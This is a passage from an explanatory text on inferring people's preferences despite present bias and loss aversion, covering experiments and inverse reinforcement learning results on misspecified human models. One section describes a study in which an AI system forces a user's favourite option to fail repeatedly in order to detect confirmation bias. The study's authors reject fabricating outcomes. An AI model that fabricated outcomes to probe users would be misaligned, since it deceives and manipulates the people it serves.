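An analyst could also use a predictor to simulate a person's choices in experiments that nobody has run. In the running example, choices made in advance helped distinguish present bias from a real preference for the temptation, and an analyst could simulate those choices instead of collecting them. The simulation would be informative only if the predictor had learned how people choose in advance. If it had mostly learned to continue the pattern of choices made on the spot, it would keep picking the temptation, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the person had no present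 bias.

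## Which observations separate a bias from a preference

An analyst can tell a bias from a preference when something changes the effect of the bias but not the person's valuation. Choices made in advance are useful for this reason. If a simulator has learned only from choices made on the spot, the analyst can't rely on it to simulate advance choices, so somebody has to observe real ones.

In the running example, the temptation is worth 8, and the person's choices on the spot imply that the later option seems worth 7 at that moment. If v is its true value, β × v = 7. When the same person chooses in advance, β shrinks both options, and the person takes the later one 80.2 percent of the time. The log of those odds is 1.4, so

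β × v − β × 8 = 1.4

Substituting 7 for β × v gives 8β = 5.6, so β = 0.7 and v = 10. Finding these two values requires both sets of choices.

Many other changes to the offer would not have separated β from v. Doubling the later reward, for example, would have made it seem worth an immediate 14, but 14 = β × 2v has the same solutions as 7 = β × v.

The calculation also requires v to be the same on both occasions. If the person has a harder week than expected, or finds out that the later reward is dull, their choice will change for reasons unrelated to β. A good experiment keeps changes in v to a minimum.

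### Working now or next week

In much of the early research on present bias, people chose between amounts of money paid at different dates. Someone who takes $50 today over $55 next month may have a low β, but people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. However impatient they are, a person with savings could choose the $55, spend $50 from the bank today and end up with more money.

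They may also doubt that the experimenter will pay them next month. In an earlier example, a person who believed that three in ten delayed offers fall through behaved exactly as if β were 0.7, even when choosing in advance. A trusted guarantee of payment would separate the two explanations. The later option would then be worth its full 10 to the person with the false belief, who would wait 88 percent of the time, while the present-biased person would still wait only 27 percent.

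Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, report that present bias almost disappeared on average in several experiments that made payments reliable and equally convenient at every date. They therefore designed a seven-week experiment about unpleasant work, which people can't borrow or put in a bank. (A journal published the final version in 2015.)

The experiment had 102 participants at Berkeley, and the main analysis used 80 of them. There were two jobs, transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and completing lines in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates, with each extra task in week 2 saving them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, just before starting work, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The computer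 then picked one of the 20 decisions at random, and the participants had to carry it out.

Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, regardless of how they had divided the work. Participants did ten tasks of each job every week before making any decisions, so they had to log in every week and the work was fresh in their minds when they decided. The jobs, exchange rates and pay were the same in weeks 1 and 2, but by week 2 that week's work was immediate.

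The researchers assumed that doing e tasks, on top of the ten compulsory ones, has a cost of (e + 10)^g. The more g exceeds 1, the more people want to spread the work evenly. At a rate of one for one, the person minimises the total cost when

(tasks in week 2 + 10) / (tasks in week 3 + 10) = (weight on week 3 relative to week 2)^(1/(g − 1))

People's responses to the different exchange rates determine g, estimated at about 1.59. The weekly δ was almost exactly 1. In week 1, weeks 2 and 3 are both in the future, so β makes no difference and a typical participant would assign 25 of 50 tasks to each. In week 2, the weight on week 3 falls to β, estimated at 0.888, so the same person would do about 21.5 tasks and leave 28.5 for week 3. Averaged over all the exchange rates, participants actually planned 26.6 tasks for week 2 and then chose 24.1 when that week came.

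An analyst who saw only the decisions made in week 2 could have explained them with a weekly δ of 0.888 and no present bias, or with a slight preference for working in week 3.

The participants also divided sums of $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with immediate payments made in cash in the laboratory:

| What people divided | Estimated β | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greek transcription | 0.900 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
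| Tetris | 0.877 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Both jobs together | 0.888 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Money, all delays | 0.974 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Money, three-week delays only | 0.988 | 0.97 to 1.01 |

The estimates for individuals varied widely. Fifty-six percent of people were present-biased about work, but 29 percent showed the opposite pattern, choosing to do more immediate work than they had planned. A person's β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money (−0.05 among the 75 people with both estimates). The correlation was 0.24 in a cruder comparison that used all six weeks of decisions and only classified people as present-biased or not.

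This is a problem for any method that learns someone's bias in one kind of task and applies it in another. Shah and colleagues called it a strong assumption that the bias stays the same across tasks, and here it fails for two decisions that the same people made in the same experiment. An analyst who used a β measured from choices about money to correct these people's choices about work would make almost no correction.

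The true β for work could be lower than 0.888, because each decision made in week 2 had only a 9 percent chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) compared choices that workers made two days ahead with choices they made when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. Economists pick one decision at random to carry out so that people will take all of them seriously, but this may also weaken the temptation they are trying to measure.

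### Wanting to be tied down

A change of plan doesn't prove present bias, since participants who cut their work in week 2 might have been busier than they expected. But someone who changes plans for that reason should want to stay flexible, while someone who knows they are present-biased should want to be held to the original plan.

In week 4, before a second round of the same decisions, participants could choose to give their plans a 90 percent chance of taking effect, or keep the earlier arrangement, which gave that chance to whatever they decided on the day. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 favoured their plans. That share is weak evidence by itself, since 80 coin tosses could easily produce 47 heads. Their earlier behaviour is more informative, because these 47 people had cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Present bias explains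 this connection better than unexpected busyness does.

Only about one person in ten would give up 25 cents for commitment, and about as many would give up 25 cents to avoid it. The stakes were tiny, so these choices may not reflect a lack of interest in commitment. Even for the people who chose commitment, the usual change of plan affected only about three minutes of work. Augenblick and colleagues also caution that their price list may have been too coarse to measure such small differences.

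Wanting commitment is good evidence of present bias, but not wanting it does little to rule the bias out, because naive people, who don't foresee their bias, see no need to commit. Researchers can measure this foresight by asking people to predict their own choices. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) did this with 100 participants over seven weeks in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. The participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when those dates came.

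Participants wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was on any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions accounted for at most 24 percent of this bias, meaning they expected to behave as if β were about 0.96 or higher. People with so little foresight would rarely pay for commitment, even though they would often benefit from it.

Cerrone and colleagues (2026) point out that because participants in these experiments weigh work against wages, the analysis has to assume that present bias, and people's awareness of it, are the same for effort and for money. The results for work and money in the table above suggest that they are not.

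Augenblick and Rabin also found that people wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they decided just after working instead of just before. Economists call this projection bias, in which people treat their present mood as a guide to how they will feel later. Choices made in advance therefore don't always show what someone wants without distortion. A tired person may plan too little work for next week, and an analyst who treats that plan as the standard will misjudge the preference. This is why it mattered that participants in the earlier experiment did the same compulsory tasks before every decision.

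People can also abandon plans without being present-biased, if they were too optimistic about how much time or energy they would have. DellaVigna and Malmendier could not rule out this kind of explanation for their gym members. In a discussion paper, Breig, Gibson and Shrader separated optimism from present bias by giving people information about their own past choices. This information can correct an optimist's forecast, and therefore the plan, but it shouldn't remove a taste for immediate rewards. They reject the hypothesis that present bias is the only source of inconsistency, and their results are consistent with optimism. Optimism would also help explain why so few people accept offers of commitment.

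### Inferring discounting from everyday records

Shopping records and employment histories seldom include the same choice made both in advance and on the spot. Economists who fit dynamic discrete choice models to such records usually assume a value for the discount factor. Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting unknowns.

Suppose a person faces ten different situations with two possible actions in each. Their policy consists of ten probabilities, so the analyst has ten numbers to work with. Even if the analyst assumes that one action in each situation is worth nothing, there are ten rewards to find. The person's beliefs about which situation will follow each action add 200 more unknowns, and the discount factor adds one. Economists normally eliminate the 200 by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This leaves 11 unknowns with exponential discounting and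 12 with present bias, still with only ten numbers. (The assumption about beliefs also rules out, without any evidence, the person who wrongly thinks that delayed offers fall through.)

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves that counting gives the right impression here. For any β and δ, some set of rewards exactly reproduces the behaviour of a sophisticated person. The analyst starts with the last choice, where the log odds give the rewards directly because there is no future to consider. These rewards determine how much it is worth to arrive at the last choice in each situation. The analyst multiplies that value by the assumed βδ, subtracts the product from the log odds of the previous choice, and treats the remainder as the reward for that choice. The same steps always work for earlier choices, because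 the rewards absorb any error in β and δ.

The analyst therefore needs an outside assumption. Economists commonly use an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that some circumstance changes what a person can expect in the future but not the immediate reward of a particular action. If the person's behaviour responds to that circumstance, it can only be because they care about the future, and the strength of the response shows how much.

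Abbring and colleagues illustrate the idea with margarine. Suppose that buying brand A makes a shopper more attached to it. The current price of brand B doesn't affect how much the shopper enjoys a tub of A today, but it helps predict B's price next week, and so how much an attachment to A might cost. If people who aren't yet attached to A become less likely to buy it when B is cheap, compared with buying no margarine, they are presumably thinking ahead. The restriction would fail if, for example, people enjoyed A less when they knew B was cheaper.

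Two such restrictions give as many equations as unknowns. Suppose an analyst works out the weights a shopper gives to rewards one week and two weeks away. The first weight is βδ and the second is βδ², so dividing the second by the first gives δ. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.2, then δ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. But small measurement errors change the answer a lot. If the analyst measures the second weight as 0.24, then δ = 0.6 and β = 0.67, and if they measure it as 0.18, then δ = 0.45 and β = 0.89.

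The real equations are more complicated because they account for what the person expects to choose later, and more than one pair of β and δ can solve them. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, the number of solutions is finite. For problems with no fixed end, it is at most the square of the number of situations. The margarine model has 120 situations, so the upper limit is 14,400 pairs, though its 3,400 usable restrictions can help narrow them down.

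Their simulation shows how hard precise estimation can be. They generated choices for a million sophisticated people over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. But when they used the simulated choices instead, and repeated the exercise 100 times, the estimates were spread along the curve where β × δ = 0.4. The data were enough to estimate the product fairly well, but not each value separately. Fitting a model without present bias gave δ = 0.40, so an analyst who had never considered present bias would have concluded that these people were just very impatient.

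The product βδ may be enough to predict how people trade off this period against the next, but it is not enough to work out what would serve them best. Correcting for present bias would raise the weight on next period's rewards from 0.4 to 0.5 if β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, but from 0.4 to 0.8 if β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

The method also assumes that people foresee their own behaviour, but Augenblick and Rabin's participants mostly did not. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang had earlier proposed a way to estimate β, δ and the degree of naivety together, and applied it to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later showed that Fang and Wang's main proof was incorrect. In a study of insecticide-treated bed nets, Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues proved a result for partially naive people, using a three-period model and a particular set of restrictions.

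Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions are a roundabout way of detecting present bias, because such restrictions don't focus on its defining feature, the preference reversal. They suggest looking for evidence that people willingly restrict their own future options, as in the experiments. They also warn that an apparent reversal in field data may have an ordinary explanation. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year, might just be unusually hungry today.

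In some settings, it is clear what people want, which supplies the missing information. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want to win the game and used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about the chances of winning. The same strategy could work for inferring a bias, but only where the person's goal is clear.

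### Gambles with gains, losses or both

Loss aversion affects a choice only when one outcome is a loss and another is not. If every outcome is a gain, λ doesn't appear in the calculation. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them equally and doesn't change which gamble is better. An analyst can therefore measure the other parts of prospect theory with gambles that have only gains or only losses, then find λ with mixed gambles. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) developed a method of this kind that assumes no particular formula for the value function.

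Suppose a person is indifferent between an even chance of 100 or 16 and an even chance of 169 or 4. They are also indifferent between an even chance of 169 or 16 and an even chance of 256 or 4. In both cases, the increase in the larger prize exactly offsets the drop in the smaller prize from 16 to 4. So the increase from 100 to 169 is worth as much to the person as the increase from 169 to 256. This holds however the person distorts probabilities, because the decision weights are the same in both comparisons.

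If the value function has the form x^s, the only exponent above zero that makes these two increases equal is s = 0.5, which gives values of 10, 13 and 16. The analyst can then find the decision weight w that the person gives to the larger prize. The increase in the larger prize raises its value by 3, and the decrease in the smaller one, from √16 to √4, lowers its value by 2. Because the person is indifferent, w × 3 = (1 − w) × 2, so w = 0.4.

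Similar questions about losses give the curvature and the decision weight for losses. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.44. Finally, the person says that an even chance of winning 484 or losing 100 is just as good as no bet. Then

0.4 × √484 = λ × 0.44 × √100

which gives 8.8 = 4.4λ, so λ = 2. An analyst who had asked only the last question, and assumed linear values and undistorted probabilities, would have concluded that λ was 4.84. (The distortions here are larger than most people's, to make the effect easy to see.)

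Tversky and Kahneman's earlier test uses the same principle. They added $70 to the fixed amounts so that no outcome was a loss, which removes the effect of λ while keeping the amounts of money at stake much the same. But both approaches require the analyst to know where gains end and losses begin. A participant who expected to earn 50 from the session may count a prize of 16 as a loss, and λ then affects the answers that were supposed to exclude it. Also, when later questions depend on earlier answers, a careless first answer distorts everything after it.

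Few datasets measure risk aversion, loss aversion and discounting in the same people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measures all three in 2,058 Americans, who answered more than 500 questions over four sessions. The survey included separate questions for risk aversion, loss aversion, the discount rate and present bias, as well as 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a randomly chosen price. The data are public, so researchers could check whether a λ measured from gambles helps to explain what the same person buys. The last session repeated the purchases and several well-known experiments on biases, but not the questions that measured λ and β, so the data can't show how stable a person's λ and β are over time.

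### Why uncertain decisions are informative

A choice between certain outcomes shows only which one the person prefers, while a choice between uncertain outcomes can also show by how much. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) studied decisions between two actions where either could turn out to be a mistake. They found that preferences are easier to infer when the decision is more uncertain, and that this can hold even when the person decides imperfectly.

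A doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a disease can do harm by leaving a sick patient untreated or by treating a healthy one. If every patient has either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of being sick, treating only the second group makes sense unless one mistake is at least 99 times as bad as the other. An analyst would therefore learn almost nothing about how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. But if the doctor sees patients with every level of risk and starts treating at 20 percent, the expected harms of the two mistakes must be equal at that point. The harm of missing the disease times 0.2 equals the harm of needless treatment times 0.8, so the doctor judges missing the disease to be four times as bad as needless treatment.

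However, uncertainty can introduce another bias. Doctors who weight probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's median student did for losses would treat a 20 percent chance as 0.26 and an 80 percent chance as 0.67. If such a doctor starts treating at a 20 percent chance of disease, they consider missing the disease only about 2.6 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. To separate the doctor's priorities from the distortion, the analyst would need a further comparison, such as the same two mistakes at different probabilities.

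### Changing what happens to the person

An AI system that interacts with someone can create informative situations rather than wait for them to arise. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Lucas Biechy and colleagues analyse when this would help to detect a user whose perception of events is distorted.

The simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with some unknown probability. After each choice, the user updates their beliefs about that option. For the next choice, the user draws a random guess of each option's success probability from those beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. The observer sees only which options the user picks.

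The first kind of bias is a fixed distortion. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. Suppose u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, and two options really succeed 90 percent and 50 percent of the time. The user will perceive success 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the time with the first option and 50 percent with the second. An unbiased user whose options succeeded 74 and 50 percent of the time would perceive success at the same rates, and so would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues confirmed in simulations that even the best possible statistical rule could identify the type of user correctly only half the time. An observer who also saw the real successes and failures could tell the two apart.

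The second kind is confirmation bias, in which the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on a bad option forever. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices.

The same stubbornness makes confirmation bias detectable. If the observer repeatedly makes the user's favourite option fail, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will barely respond. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which caused failures only when users chose the option themselves, needed 27 rounds but subjected unbiased users to an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

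The results leave some cases open:

| What the observer does | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watches choices only | Cannot detect it | Nobody has proved whether detection is possible |
| Forces failures | Cannot detect it if the user always recognises failures; otherwise an open question | Can detect it if the bias is strong and the user starts out confident |

Forced failures don't help when v = 0 because both users then recognize that every forced failure was forced. The test changes the user's experience but not the effect of the bias, so it doesn't satisfy the principle at the start of this section.

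No real product could make its users fail 16 times in a row, and Biechy and colleagues say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to, using evidence that people can check for themselves. The detection rule also assumes only two kinds of user. A real person who sticks with an option through a run of failures might have confirmation bias, or might correctly believe that something unusual is going on.

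A loss-averse person who loses 100 knows that they lost 100, and a present-biased person knows what the later option will pay, so loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting are not distortions of this kind. The theorem about fixed distortions therefore doesn't show that λ or β is impossible to infer, and forced failures are not a way to measure them. A person with β = 0.7 who values the later option at 10 also behaves, when choosing on the spot, like an unbiased person in a world where it is worth 7. But an analyst can distinguish the two by moving the choice to an earlier date, and can similarly separate λ from a preference by removing the losses.

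None of these comparisons can rule out a planner with every sign reversed, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof, because the experiments all rely on the assumption that people are generally trying to get what they want.

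## What happens when the bias model is wrong

Every estimate of a bias is somewhat wrong, and most analysts will borrow theirs from studies of other people. In the running example, the temptation is worth 8, and the person's choices on the spot show that the later option seems worth 7 at that moment. The analyst divides the 7 by the β they assume:

| Assumed β | Inferred value of the later option | Recommendation |
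|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 7.0 | Take the temptation |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | Take the temptation |
| 0.875 | 8.0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 8.75 | Wait |
| 0.7 (correct) | 10.0 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | Wait |

The ranking is right only if the assumed β is below 0.875. An analyst who assumes 0.9 gives the same bad advice as one who ignores the bias. So does an analyst who uses 0.888, the average that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated for unpleasant work.

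An analyst who ranks the options correctly can still make wrong recommendations when other alternatives are available. At 0.8, the analyst would wrongly recommend an alternative worth 9 now over the later option. At 0.5, the analyst would wrongly recommend waiting over taking something worth 12 now.

The harm is limited, though. An analyst who assumes β is 0.9 when it is really 0.7 wrongly recommends the temptation only if the later option is worth less than 8 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 10.3, so the person loses at most 10.3 − 8 = 2.3. If the analyst assumes 0.72, the person loses at most about 0.23. Small errors in β do little harm here only because the analyst is right about everything else, including that waiting has no value of its own. Researchers seem to disagree about whether small errors are harmless in general.

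### Simulated people with known biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to measure how much a wrong bias model harms preference inference. A study of real people would have had no independent record of what each person wanted.

They started from the Bellman equation, which an unbiased planner uses to work out how much it is worth to be in a situation s:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of the average of [r + δ × V(s′)]

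Here r is the immediate reward, and the average is over the situations s′ that might follow. Each bias changes one part of the equation. For loss aversion, a distorted reward replaces r:

log(1 + r) for gains

−c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

The factor c does the job of λ. For hyperbolic discounting, the equation becomes

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of the average of [r + V(s′)] / [1 + k × V(s′)]

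Neither is quite the bias that earlier sections described. The logarithm shrinks large rewards, so no value of c reproduces the unbiased planner. In the hyperbolic version, a single reward R that is d steps away is worth R / (1 + kRd). This value falls hyperbolically with delay, but it falls faster for larger rewards. With k = 0.01, this planner prefers 100 now to 110 a step later, and it still prefers the 100 when both are 30 steps further off (3.23 against 3.13). The ranking of two rewards never changes as they approach, so the simulation leaves out the preference reversals that make hyperbolic discounting distinctive.

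Chan and colleagues also modelled random noise, overestimated control, optimism or pessimism, caring about the best moment instead of the total, and two kinds of short-sightedness. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. In each problem, three situations had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The analyst watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate.

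The analyst's score was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the analyst finally assigns to the true reward function. An analyst certain of the true reward function scores 0, and one who spreads belief evenly over 64 candidates scores 4.16. The loss has no upper limit for an analyst who becomes confident in a false reward function.

When the analyst treated biased people as noisy-rational, inference often scored worse than ignoring their behaviour. The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities, that the temptation is better by 1 or that it is worse by 2, and the second is true. Before any observations, the log loss is 0.69. Each choice then adds about 1 to the loss on average, so after ten choices the analyst gives the truth a probability of around 1 in 20,000.

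An analyst who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better in many cases than one who assumed noisy rationality. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others discounted the future too steeply. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for the other still worked better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. Confusing the hyperbolic and present-biased formulas may therefore also be better than ignoring the bias, although the simulations didn't test that mix-up. An analyst who does better can still make the wrong recommendation, as the table above shows.

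### How a bias can carry information

For every type of bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which an analyst with a correct model of the bias learned more about people's preferences than from unbiased behaviour. They had expected unbiased people's preferences to be the easiest to infer.

Choices made without bias or error can reveal little about how much someone values an option. Suppose the later option is worth either 10 or 14, and the temptation is worth 8. An unbiased person who never slips waits in both cases, so the analyst can't tell which value is correct. A person with β = 0.7 takes the temptation if the later option is worth 10, because it seems worth 7, and waits if it is worth 14, because it seems worth 9.8. An analyst who knows β can therefore infer the value from one choice.

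The bias can also destroy information. If the later option is worth either 7 or 10, the unbiased person's choice shows which, but the biased person takes the temptation in both cases. Chan and colleagues found that many strengths of bias, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, and their statistical comparison used the best setting for each type of bias. So a known bias can help inference, but there is no reason to expect that it usually does.

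Random noise in a person's choices helps for a related reason, because how often they pick the worse option shows how much better the other one is. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidate rewards, there are problems in which noisily rational behaviour identifies the right reward while perfectly rational behaviour gives no information about which is right.

They don't explain why loss aversion was the exception. Their loss-averse planner plans perfectly for distorted rewards, so its choices may reveal as little about the true rewards as the unbiased planner's do. The formula also shrinks large rewards, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of λ alone.

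They found the same benefit in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences were. More short-sighted drivers swerved around the car in front if they cared enough about speed:

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss (1.386 = no information) | Share of reward obtained from a single best estimate |
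|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 98% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 86% |

The last column, from a second inference method, shows a smaller practical gain. The analyst learned almost nothing about the most far-sighted driver's preferences, but a plan based on the estimate got 86 percent of the reward.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They concede that benefiting from a bias, rather than just limiting the damage, requires a precise model of it.

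### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether better models of people always lead to better inferences. They measured the error in the assumed planner by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the log ratio between an action's true probability and the probability the analyst's model gives it. The divergence is zero when the assumed planner behaves exactly as the person does.

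A small error in the bias model can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single unknown, θ, determines what they like. If θ is near 0 they prefer low numbers, and if it is near 1 they prefer high ones. Their choices follow the noisy-rational formula, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the formula implies to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. An analyst who doesn't know this sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0.

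If the interval is small enough, the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. With an interval a trillionth wide, the person lands in it about 3 times in 10,000. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any assumed planner and any set of observations, if actions vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half the largest possible value, however small the divergence.

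The construction is contrived, as they point out. It places the quirk exactly where the observations fall, so whoever builds it must know the observations first. The recorded action is the person's most likely one, but it isn't typical of them. A long record of this person's behaviour would contain more low numbers than high ones, and would lead the analyst close to the truth.

The good news needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the behaviour best. The other, strong log-concavity, concerns the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount m, so it can have only one peak. Then

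average squared error in the reward ≤ 2 × divergence / m

With unlimited data, the inferred reward is the one at which the analyst's model fits best. The model fits less well at the true reward, but the shortfall can't exceed the divergence, because no model fits better than the person's own probabilities. Since the curve bends by at least m, an error of size e makes the shortfall at least m × e² / 2. So m × e² / 2 is at most the divergence.

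In the running example, changing the assumed β from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the divergence from 0.46 to 0.11 and the squared error from 4.9 to 1.6. The better bias model gives a smaller error, as the theorem implies.

The guarantee weakens as m gets small, which happens when people nearly always do the same thing. Under the noisy-rational formula with α = 1, someone who picks an option 99.9 percent of the time values it 6.9 more than the alternative, and someone who picks it 99.99 percent of the time values it 9.2 more. A difference of 0.09 percentage points in behaviour therefore changes the inferred difference in value by 2.3.

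The assumption can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues describe a small map on which going up is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As the reward rises, that move becomes less likely and then more likely again. The likelihood curve therefore has two peaks, and nearly identical behaviour can point to very different rewards.

They also derive a limit on the divergence when the analyst has the wrong discount factor:

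divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in δ / [(1 − assumed δ) × (1 − true δ)]

With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit on the error is 500, which is far too large to be reassuring. The formula shows that the error vanishes as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but not that it is safe for the discount factor to be off by 0.01.

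Their experiments are more reassuring. On three small maps, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or discounted the future too steeply. The analyst, who assumed neither bias, had to infer the reward for reaching a distant goal. In a spacecraft-landing video game, simulated players either had wrong beliefs about the controls or hadn't finished learning the game, and the analyst had to infer where they wanted to land. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

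To test this with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a network to imitate them. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then had the analyst assume a mixture of near-perfect play and this human-like play. As the human-like share increased, the inferred landing place got closer to the true one.

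This supports their conclusion, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, and the analyst's model was improved by mixing in the same network that stood in for the players. An analyst who adds present bias to a model when people's actual bias is optimism may not get steadily closer to the truth. None of the experiments included loss aversion or preference reversals.

### When a tiny error is enough

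Skalse and Abate reach much more pessimistic conclusions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the first of their several papers on the subject, identifies exactly which mistakes the usual models tolerate. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality but has the wrong choice precision still ranks every policy correctly. If the person's errors don't follow the noisy-rationality formula at all, the analyst still finds the best policy as long as the best action in each situation is also the person's most likely one. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no mistakes.

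An analyst can ignore a bias and still rank the options correctly if the person chooses the best option most often. If the later option were worth 12, a person with β = 0.7 would see it as worth 8.4 and choose it about 60 percent of the time. An analyst who ignored present bias would underrate the later option but still rank it first. When the later option is worth 10, the bias makes the person choose a worse option most often, and the analyst would wrongly rank that option first.

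An analyst can also assume less about how people choose, but may then learn less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still finding out what they like. If the analyst assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can eventually identify a best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last, but they can't learn how much better it is than the alternatives. Learning that takes a stronger assumption, such as that the person becomes noisy-rational with accurate estimates. Even the weaker assumption rules out someone who never overcomes a present bias, because their losses continue at the same rate.

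In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that, for all the standard models, a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be as large as about 0.5. The same is true if the analyst is slightly wrong about what each action leads to.

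The proof uses the loans that make rewards ambiguous even under a correct model. Suppose the true δ is 0.95 and the analyst assumes 0.94. The analyst can fit the behaviour equally well after adding 940 to the reward for entering some situation and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it, because 940 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 0. At the true discount factor, the two changes together are worth 940 − 950 = −10, which may be enough to make a good route look bad. With a loan a hundred times larger, they would be worth −1,000. Skalse and Abate leave the case of hyperbolic discounting open, though their later work on ambiguity gives little reason to expect it to be any safer.

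They also prove that, for any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, a small change in behaviour can correspond to a complete reversal of preferences. For example, a noisy-rational person with α = 1 chooses an option 50.25 percent of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75 percent of the time if it is worse by 0.01. Even a slight flaw in the analyst's model could hide this difference. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can contain large rewards that are cancelled by later penalties, which still leaves the person almost indifferent.

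### Why the results differ

These theorems are consistent with each other because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits best, which excludes the loans. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one that gives 940 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it. If an analyst in the previous example knew that every reward lay between −20 and 20, the inferred rewards could differ from the true ones by at most 40, and an error of 0.01 in δ would shift the comparison by at most 0.4.

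They also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so mistaking +0.01 for −0.01 hardly matters. Skalse and Abate ignore the overall size of the rewards, so the same mistake is the worst error possible. They object to using distance because it can be tiny when two reward functions rank every policy in opposite orders, and huge when the rankings are identical.

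Each measure suits a different case. When someone really is almost indifferent between two snacks, recommending the wrong one does no harm, and Skalse and Abate's measure exaggerates the problem. But choices show how large a difference in value is only relative to the noise in those choices. A distracted person clicking through a page of pension options may choose the better one 50.25 percent of the time, even though the difference will matter a great deal to them later. A measure that treats small differences as unimportant would then be misleading.

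The pessimistic theorems concern the worst case, so one strange reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that limiting the possible rewards, or weighting them by plausibility, may make the results less pessimistic. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best reward, which most real problems lack, and for relying on log-concavity without establishing when it holds. Hong and colleagues list both as limitations and warn that using their bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

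An analyst correcting for present bias or loss aversion can therefore trust the optimistic result only as much as the outside knowledge about rewards that supports it. In the running example, that knowledge was that waiting has no value in itself. If the analyst knows this, the person loses at most about 0.23 when β is off by 0.02, but an analyst who doesn't know it can't tell which option is better even with the correct β.

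### Long plans

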